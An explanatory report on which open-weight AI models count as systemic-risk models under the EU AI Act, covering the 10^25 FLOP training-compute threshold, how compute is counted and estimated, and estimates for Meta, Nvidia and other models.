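# Which open-weight AI models count as systemic-risk models under the EU AI Act

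## What is a systemic-risk model under the EU AI Act, and why does it matter for open weights?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the trained networks that developers build into many different products. According to the European Commission's Q&A on the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Chapter V places extra duties on developers of an upper tier of these models, called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short.

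A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever the terms of its licence. Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek are familiar examples. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model, alter it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Systemic-risk status matters for open-weight models because the Act excuses many open-source developers from part of the ordinary paperwork, but withdraws that relief once a model counts as a systemic-risk model.

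The main test for the upper tier is an amount of arithmetic. Training consists of an enormous number of calculations on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store approximate real numbers. Each calculation is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total is the model's training compute. The Act draws its line at 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. A processor performing a million billion operations a second would need about 317 years to get there, and ten thousand of them running in parallel would need a little under twelve days. (FLOP is a total. The similar-looking FLOPS is a speed, operations per second.)

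### The two tiers

The lower tier covers every general-purpose AI model. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the current Act, reproduces the definition in Article 3(63). It covers a model that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many downstream products. The definition gives developers nothing to measure, but in July 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a rule of thumb. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or produce images or video from text. That is roughly the compute used to train a model with one billion parameters on a large body of data.

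The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech meets the rule but is not a general-purpose model, because it does only one narrow task. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is a general-purpose model if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

The Guidelines (C(2025) 5045) do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through its AI Office, and has committed to basing enforcement on the Guidelines along with a case-by-case assessment. A developer who reads the Act differently may be right, but would probably have to defend that reading. The 10^25 figure has a stronger legal basis than the 10^23 figure because it is in the Act itself, not just the Guidelines.

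The two thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred. A language model trained with 10^24 FLOP will usually be a general-purpose model with only the ordinary duties, unless the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model.

### How a model enters the upper tier

Article 51(1), as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, classifies a model as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII when making that decision, and can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it.

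Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if they "match or exceed" those seen so far in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models and that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from harm that has already happened or can reasonably be foreseen, whether to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security or to society at large. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products that other people build on the model. An earlier European Commission Q&A describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

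It is hard to determine whether a model matches the best in the world without agreed tests. The Act provides for indicators and benchmarks for this purpose. In the meantime, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the cumulative compute used for its training is greater than 10^25 FLOP. Detailed rules determine which compute counts toward that total. In defending its lower threshold, the European Commission explains that compute is useful because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number that a developer can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

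Most systemic-risk models enter the tier automatically, without a decision by an official. A model's provider is the person or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but under the Guidelines this does not suspend the provider's duties.

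The term "designation" is best reserved for the rarer route, a Commission decision that makes a particular model a systemic-risk model. The Commission can designate a model that it judges equivalent under Annex XIII, even one below the threshold. It can also designate a model whose provider failed to give it the required notice, in which case the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, not from the date of the decision. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP therefore needs no designation, and the lack of one is not evidence that a model falls outside the systemic-risk tier.

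The definition and the compute threshold can also diverge. Under the Guidelines, the level of capability that counts as high-impact expressly rises as the best models improve, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. A model can therefore exceed the threshold while being much less capable than the best models, or fall below it while being nearly as capable. This matters for open weights because a developer with a modest computing budget may still produce a strong model.

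The Act presumes a model to be a systemic-risk model when its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, and it sets no parameter count that triggers the same presumption. Readers often look for the threshold in a model's size, perhaps because recital 98, in the Act's preamble, treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as displaying significant generality. That recital concerns general-purpose status, the lower tier. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data of another needs about as much compute. The larger of two models can therefore fall below 10^25 while the smaller one exceeds it.

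### What the label changes for an open-weight model

Every provider of a general-purpose model starts from the same duties in Articles 53 and 54. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to developers who build the model into their own products. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. A provider established outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before placing the model on the market.

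Open-source developers are exempt from three of these duties: providing technical documentation, giving information to downstream developers and appointing a representative. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission adds, in its questions and answers on the Guidelines, that the developer must not monetise the release. Some open-weight models therefore don't qualify. If a licence lets anyone download a model but forbids them to modify or redistribute it, the provider has all the ordinary duties, even if the model's training compute is far below 10^25 FLOP.

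For a systemic-risk model all three exemptions fall away, whatever the licence.

| Duty | Below the upper tier, no exemption | Below the upper tier, qualifying open-source release | Systemic-risk model, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
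| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 55 duties | No | No | Yes |

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The provider must also track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

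A developer can comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that lists specific measures for meeting these duties, or by showing the European Commission that it has another adequate way to meet them. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the code.

These duties are harder to apply to a published model than to a closed one. Under the Guidelines, risk assessment and mitigation continue throughout the model's lifecycle, which starts with the main training run and goes on after release. The developer of a closed model can add a filter to its service or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can issue a corrected version, but people who already have the old files may keep using them. The security safeguards that the European Commission names are partly meant to prevent theft, but there is little left to steal once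 the weights are public. In practice, developers of open-weight models must therefore rely mostly on evaluation and security measures before publication.

A company in the United States or China that releases a qualifying open-source model is exempt from appointing a representative in the EU, unless the model is classed as systemic-risk. In that case the company must appoint one, and the representative must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market and respond to the AI Office's requests.

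### The timetable and the 2026 amendment

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, the AI Office offered to work informally with providers, especially those that had signed the code. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply for that model, as the Commission confirms in its guidance on the Act.

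In July 2026 the EU made its first substantive amendments to the Act, through what officials call the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. Its best-known effect is to delay the duties for high-risk AI systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. "High-risk" depends on what a system is for, such as hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement, whereas "systemic risk" depends on a model's capabilities and impact. The dates for general-purpose models did not change.

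The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) leaves the original wording of Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. Its amendments skip from Article 50(7) to Article 56(6), so they don't affect the threshold, the notification procedure, the open-source exemptions or the additional duties for systemic-risk models. In Article 111, the regulation replaces paragraph 2 and adds a paragraph 4, but does not change paragraph 3, which contains the August 2027 deadline. Article 113(b), which made Chapter V apply from 2 August 2025, is also unchanged.

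Two of the amendments are closely related to this subject. One removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU through an implementing act, though providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The other rewrote Article 97 but kept the Commission's power to change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, subject to a veto by the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

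## How is a model's training compute counted and estimated?

The presumption in Article 51(2) depends on the "cumulative" computation used for training, which covers more than the main training run. Recital 111 includes activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission based its counting rules on this recital and set them out in the annex to its Guidelines, "Training compute of general-purpose AI models". Providers count the compute themselves. They should forecast the total before the main run starts, since they have to reserve the hardware by then anyway, and track it afterwards.

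The July 2025 text of the Guidelines appears to be the latest version, and the European Commission still offered it on its download page in August 2026. The Commission has said it will review the Guidelines when experience or technology requires it, and that its list of exclusions may change. Some of the document's internal cross-references lead to the wrong paragraph, so looking up a rule by its section title is safer.

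### What goes into the total

Most of the computation usually goes into pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model acquires general abilities from a large body of text. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a prediction from these tokens in a forward pass. The training program then calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, in a backward pass. Fine-tuning repeats this process on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

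In the section "What should be estimated?", the European Commission counts any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Its general rule is wider and covers all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

Beyond the training run itself, the main compute to count is that used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material written by an AI model. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes that generated it, including those for samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. All 100 count because the developer needed them to select the ten.

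In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advised against counting the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse. They argued that such data resembles human-written text and that an auditor would struggle to tell which model wrote it. They also saw no reason to treat a company that generates data in-house differently from one that buys it. But they acknowledged that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission's rule makes no exception for purchased data, so a developer that buys private synthetic text, or collects it from another company's chatbot, may have to guess how much compute went into it.

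Several kinds of computation stay out of the total:

- Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible. The Commission's reason is that nobody may be able to distinguish it from other public data.
- Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), provided they are purely diagnostic.
- Research that improves the model only through what the staff learn from it, such as trial runs that lead to a better training method. Failed experiments in generating synthetic data also belong here if the developer discards the results.
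- Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training.
- Recomputing activations. These are intermediate results of the forward pass, which developers often delete to save memory and calculate again for the backward pass.

A provider can also leave out the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs its own model learned from. But if the provider reuses a model's weights, the compute used to train those weights counts.

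The boundary between discarded samples and failed experiments may be hard to draw. Rejected samples count if they were part of a selection that produced training data, but an entire batch that produced none does not. The Commission excludes the compute for training reward models but does not mention the compute for running them. Running them probably counts under its general rule, because their scores shape the final model. Erben and colleagues recommended the same treatment for reward models that no longer change during training.

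For models outside the systemic-risk tier, providers count only the compute that directly updates parameters. A provider checking whether its model has passed 10^23 FLOP can therefore leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, but must include it when checking against 10^25 FLOP.

The count may continue after release. Recital 111 refers to enhancements before deployment, but in the section "Notification" the European Commission tells providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle, which extends past release. An open-weight model that is below 10^25 at release could therefore cross the threshold through its developer's later updates.

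### The two formulas

In "How should training compute be estimated?", the European Commission lets providers choose any method that is accurate enough, and describes two. The hardware-based approach starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of graphics processing units (GPUs) or other chips.
- L is the length of time they ran, in seconds.
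- H is the peak theoretical performance of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is the average utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips actually achieved.

If the number of chips changed during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If it used several types of chip, H is their average peak performance, weighted by the number of each type.

One of the annex's examples is an unnamed language model with one billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 GPU hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. The hours already combine N and L, so the only conversion is from hours to seconds. The Commission takes a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and assumes 50% utilisation:

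C = 370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. According to Erben and colleagues, language model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of the theoretical peak, because chips spend time moving data or waiting for earlier steps to finish. The same 370,000 hours would come to about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 20% and about 7.9 × 10^23 at 60%. The developer can measure its utilisation, but an outsider who knows only the hours has to allow for this threefold range.

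Numerical precision is another possible source of error. Chips can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and work faster with fewer bits. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, but H, the chip's peak speed, must match the format used in training. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers typically doubles the peak speed, so a developer that trained in 8-bit but entered the 16-bit peak would report about half the true total.

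The architecture-based approach starts from the model and its data. In general, C is the number of full passes (a forward and a backward pass together) multiplied by the number of operations in each. For large dense language models, which use all their parameters for every token, this reduces to a short approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

- C is again the training compute, in FLOP.
- P is the total number of parameters.
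- D is the number of training tokens, counting repeated tokens each time.

Erben and colleagues explain that the factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass takes about two operations, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, or four. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so P should be smaller than their total parameter count.

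The annex applies this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is below even the 10^23 FLOP rule of thumb for general-purpose models. Another of the annex's examples has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The approximation leaves out some of the computation that grows with the length of the text a model processes at once. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues found that a more detailed calculation raised the estimate by only about 6%. The error would be larger for a model that trained mainly on very long texts.

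### A hypothetical model that crosses the threshold

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens. The 6 × P × D formula gives about 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, a fifth below the threshold.

One trillion of those tokens are private synthetic text. The developer generated five trillion tokens with another model of the same size and kept the best fifth. Generating text requires only forward passes, so each token takes about two operations per parameter, instead of the six needed for training.

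After pre-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on ten billion tokens of example conversations. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts mathematics and programming problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The model generates 2.5 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on all of them.

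| Activity | Calculation | FLOP | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 1.33 × 10^13 | 8.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic text | 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 10^11 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^21 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, writing the attempts | 2 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 6 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
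| Trial runs to choose a training method | Assumed | 1.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Training a reward model | Assumed | 1 × 10^23 | No |
| **Total that counts** | | **1.1 × 10^25** | |

The model's total training compute is 10% above the threshold, although pre-training alone was well below it. If the developer had published all the synthetic text, the total would have been almost exactly 10^25.

The annex does not mention reinforcement learning by name. Compute for the updates plainly counts because they change the model's parameters. Compute for generating the model's attempts should count too, because the attempts are private text that the model generated for its own training. Erben and colleagues reach the same result by asking whether the material depends on the model's current state and would lose its value elsewhere. One of their examples is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing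 against itself. Finding each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, more than 500 times the roughly 10^11 FLOP needed to learn from it, so counting only the updates would have missed nearly all the compute.

Other kinds of post-training barely affect the total. Erben and colleagues calculated that one common method, in which a model learns to prefer the better of two answers, used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for Tülu 405B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B. That is less than 1/50,000 of the compute used to train the original model. They suggested that providers should not have to itemise techniques that together use less than 20% of the compute. The Commission did not adopt that exemption in the annex, though small items usually fall within its margin of error.

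### What the 30% margin means

The European Commission accepts an estimate of training compute if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must document its method, its assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. A provider that has to notify the Commission gives the estimate to two significant figures.

With a 30% margin, an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 means the true figure could be anywhere from 7.7 × 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^25. The provider must still notify, even though part of that range is below the threshold, because under "Notification" the duty arises when the estimated value meets the threshold. The margin sets how accurate the estimate must be and does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25.

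Actual compute can also be higher than the estimate. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 may have used up to 1.04 × 10^25. It need not notify based on that estimate, but it must keep monitoring its compute. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, actual compute may exceed the 10^25 threshold.

The choice of formula can change an estimate by more than the margin. When Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, the hardware-based and architecture-based figures differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. One method could therefore put a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the other at 1.1 × 10^25. They recommended that providers report both figures, so that a large gap would alert the regulator to an error or omission. The Commission requires only one, so a provider near the threshold has some room to choose the more convenient method, as long as it can defend the result as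 its best judgement.

### How outsiders estimate undisclosed compute

Most public compute figures are estimates by outsiders, because many developers publish no total and the public can't get the figures from providers' notifications. The best-known collection comes from the research group Epoch AI, which maintains a database of more than 3,700 AI models. Where a developer has disclosed enough, Epoch AI uses the same two approaches as the Commission, multiplying parameters by data or chips by time. It labels its estimates "high-precision", "low-precision" or "speculative".

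Training compute is easier to estimate for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone can read the number of parameters from the published files. The files do not show how many tokens the developer used, and developers often disclose only the pre-training count. An estimate based on that count leaves out reinforcement learning and the generation of private synthetic data, so it is best treated as a minimum for the cumulative total. An estimate slightly below 10^25 is therefore weak evidence that a model is legally below the threshold.

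If the number of tokens is unknown, Epoch AI looks for reports of the training time and the size of the cluster, the group of connected chips that the developer used. It enters these into the hardware formula with an assumption about utilisation. Epoch AI can also divide the cost of a training run by the rental price of a GPU hour to get the number of GPU hours, which it then uses in the same formula. It did this for Mistral Large, using the prices of the cloud company Scaleway. However, cost figures are often vague. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so Epoch AI could conclude only that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

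The least direct method uses benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute of the model in question from its score, and takes the median of these estimates. Because training methods improve over time, it fits the curves only to models that use compute at least as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family.

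Epoch AI tested this method by withholding models with known compute and estimating their compute from the other models. On average, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. With an error of a factor of 5, a model estimated at 5 × 10^25 FLOP might have used only 10^25.

Estimating training compute from benchmark scores can put a model on the wrong side of the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but its benchmark scores led to an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25. That estimate was too high by a factor of 1.9, which is slightly smaller than the method's average error. For DeepSeek-V2, another Chinese open-weight model, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure. Overestimates are to be expected for developers that get unusually good results from little compute, as several makers of open-weight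 models try to do. The method can also underestimate compute. It put the largest Llama 3 model at 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25.

Epoch AI does not apply the benchmark method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores depend partly on computation at the time of use, so the scores are weaker evidence of training compute. Most leading models now reason in this way, which seriously limits the method. In its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI gave no figure for some of these models, but judged from their abilities and their developers' hardware that they were above 10^25. It listed 33 models as at or above the threshold and thought another 22 were below it but could not confidently rule them out.

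The Commission may face some of the same difficulties if it wants to check a provider's declaration. Erben and colleagues proposed that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. That could reveal undercounting, but the Qwen result suggests it would also draw attention to honest developers with efficient methods. Erben and colleagues also suggested protecting whistleblowers and obtaining usage data from cloud companies, but noted that it was unclear whether the Act gave legal authority to demand such data. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November 2026 three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute. Their open letter objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on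 what providers declare about themselves.

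## Which models from Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Mistral are above the threshold?

Four open-weight models from these companies were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, on current estimates: Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 and xAI's Grok-2. All four first appeared between June and August 2024. The evidence is strong for the Nvidia and Meta models, fairly good for Grok-2 and weak for Mistral Large 2. The companies' later open-weight models all fall below the threshold where public figures allow an estimate, even one with 550 billion parameters.

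Most of the figures come from Epoch AI. For its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware for very large training runs, including Meta, Nvidia and xAI. It checked other developers, including Mistral, only briefly, so the list is more likely to have missed a Mistral model. Epoch AI's later table runs to September 2025. For newer models, the estimates below apply the 6 × P × D formula to developers' published numbers.

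### Meta

Llama 3.1 405B is the easiest of these models to classify. Meta trained it, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens and released it on 23 July 2024:

C ≈ 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*Compute-intensive models*, a set of entries from Epoch AI's database, notes that Meta's own paper states the same total.

The hardware-based formula can test whether that total is plausible. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, which have a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Nvidia reported a utilisation of 41–42% for a model that it trained on the same type of chip and released a month earlier. At 41%, Meta's cluster would have needed about 66 days (5.7 million seconds), or 26 million GPU hours:

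C = 16,384 × 5.7 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.41 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The run time in this calculation is derived from the total, so it can check whether the total is plausible but can't confirm it independently. At 41% utilisation, the cluster would have passed the 10^25 FLOP threshold after 17 days. At 20%, the bottom of the typical range that Erben and colleagues give, it would have taken 36 days.

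Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold even after subtracting the Commission's 30% margin of error, which leaves about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. To stay below 10^25, Meta could have trained on only about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the number it reported. The formula also leaves out fine-tuning, which can only raise the total. The much cruder benchmark method also puts the model above the threshold. When Epoch AI fitted its curves without the Llama 3 family, it estimated 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP from the benchmark scores.

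Anyone can download the weights, but Meta's licence restricts some uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. Those terms don't affect whether the model counts as a systemic-risk model.

Meta's models with 70 billion parameters are closer to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but probably below it. Epoch AI estimates 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP for Llama 3 70B, from April 2024, and 6.9 × 10^24 for Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024. Its benchmark test used 6.3 × 10^24 for the middle-sized Llama 3 model. The two Llama 3 figures differ by about 25%, less than the usual difference between the two formulas. If the true compute were 30% above the higher figure, it would be 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The estimate from benchmark scores was 2.0 × 10^25 for the middle-sized model, but that method overestimated compute here, as it did for other models.

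Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Both are mixture-of-experts models with 17 billion active parameters, out of a total of 109 billion in Scout and 400 billion in Maverick. Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion:

Scout: C ≈ 6 × 1.7 × 10^10 × 4.0 × 10^13 ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Maverick: C ≈ 6 × 1.7 × 10^10 × 2.2 × 10^13 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

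Epoch AI gives the same two figures. Scout has about a quarter of Maverick's total parameters but took nearly twice the compute. Using Maverick's total parameter count in the formula would give 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place it far above the threshold. A model with 17 billion active parameters would need about 98 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

Meta announced a third, much larger model in the family, Llama 4 Behemoth, at the same time. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP from its parameter count and dataset size, but called the figure preliminary because Meta was still training the model. In a later table, Epoch AI reports that Meta used 32,000 chips and still describes Behemoth as a preview. Neither source records a release of the weights, so Behemoth does not belong on a list of open-weight models above 10^25 FLOP, although it appears in lists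 of all models above that threshold. If Meta finished the model as planned and published the weights, it would qualify, since even a figure 30% lower would be 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

LifeArchitect.ai's *Models Table* (2026), a catalogue of more than 800 language models, lists Muse Spark, a newer Meta model, at 70 billion parameters. The catalogue's index gives no source for that figure. Even if it is right, Muse Spark could be above or below the threshold, because a dense model of that size reaches 10^25 FLOP only after training on about 24 trillion tokens.

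### Nvidia

Nvidia makes most of the chips in these calculations, and it also publishes its own language models under the name Nemotron. It released Nemotron-4 340B on 14 June 2024. This is a dense model with 340 billion parameters and 9 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × 3.4 × 10^11 × 9 × 10^12 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Nvidia trained the model on 8 trillion tokens and then on another trillion. *Compute-intensive models* says it is unclear whether the last trillion was new text or a partial repeat. This does not affect the estimate, because repeated tokens count each time.

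Nvidia disclosed the number of chips (up to 6,144 H100s) and their utilisation (41–42%), but not the length of the run. At 41% utilisation, the chips would have needed about 85 days to perform 1.8 × 10^25 operations and would have crossed the threshold after about 46. If the true total were 30% lower, it would be 1.3 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold. The margin is smaller than for Llama 3.1 405B, but Epoch AI classes its estimate as high-precision.

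The licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute Nemotron-4 340B. Nvidia sized the model to run on a single server with eight H100s, using 8-bit numbers. Any organisation that can afford one such server can therefore run a model that took thousands of chips to train.

Nvidia's largest later release, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has more parameters but took much less compute. According to Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report that accompanied its release on 4 June 2026, it is a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Nvidia pre-trained it on 20 trillion tokens:

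C ≈ 6 × 5.5 × 10^10 × 2.0 × 10^13 ≈ 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the figure for Nemotron-4 340B. If the true figure were 30% higher, it would be 8.6 × 10^24, still below the threshold.

The right input for the calculation is the 20 trillion tokens that the model processed, including repeats. Nvidia's model card (2026) gives the size of the training data as 14.8 trillion tokens, which would produce an estimate of only 4.9 × 10^24. Nvidia also did most of the pre-training in a 4-bit number format, which does not reduce the number of operations counted.

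Pre-training is only part of the legal total, so the remaining question is whether everything else could add the missing 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Several of the other stages are easy to estimate:

- Nvidia trained the model on a further 33 billion tokens to extend the length of text it can handle. The formula gives about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP.
- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, covered about 70 billion tokens in two stages, or 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP.
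- Two of the largest synthetic datasets in the model card contain 416 billion and 428 billion tokens. Nvidia generated them with models that have at most 14 billion active parameters, so producing the final text took at most about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

The formula understates the compute needed to train on very long texts, and the last item leaves out text that Nvidia generated and then rejected. But together these three items come to less than 1% of the pre-training compute, so even a large error would make little difference. Much of the synthetic data may not count, because Nvidia has published major portions of its training data. Some of those datasets require approval before download, so it is debatable whether they are publicly accessible.

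The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to bound. If the model generated its own attempts and trained on all of them, each token would take about eight operations per active parameter. At that rate, Nemotron 3 Ultra would have needed nearly 8 trillion tokens of attempts to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than a third of the number used in pre-training. Nvidia also trained more than ten specialised "teacher" models and used them to correct Ultra's own attempts. The Commission's exclusion for a larger parent model may not cover these teachers. If ten of them counted, each would have needed about 5% of the pre-training compute to bring the total to 10^25 FLOP, whereas the supervised fine-tuning of Ultra itself used about 0.35%.

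The model card also lists private search data from a third party, made with Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Nvidia would have to count the compute used to generate that data, but outsiders cannot estimate it, and Nvidia itself probably does not know how large either model is. Still, a dataset for one skill is unlikely to be large enough to put the model over the threshold. Nemotron 3 Ultra is most likely below it, and the main uncertainty is the compute used for reinforcement learning.

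Longer training would have brought the model closer to the threshold. Training became unstable after about 16 trillion tokens, and Nvidia tested schedules ending at 20 trillion and 25 trillion before choosing the shorter one. At 25 trillion tokens, pre-training alone would have taken about 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If that estimate were 30% too low, the true figure would have been above the threshold.

The model card also links to a public summary of the training content. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish one, so the summary doesn't show whether Nvidia considers this a systemic-risk model.

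Nvidia's more recent Nemotron 3.5 models are much smaller. Nvidia has published Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B, whose name indicates 30 billion parameters with 3 billion active. A converted copy published by a third party, Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, suggests there is another with 74 billion parameters and 9 billion active. The larger model would need about 185 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than nine times as many as Nemotron 3 Ultra used. Nvidia has also released models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, which raise the separate question of how the Act treats modified models.

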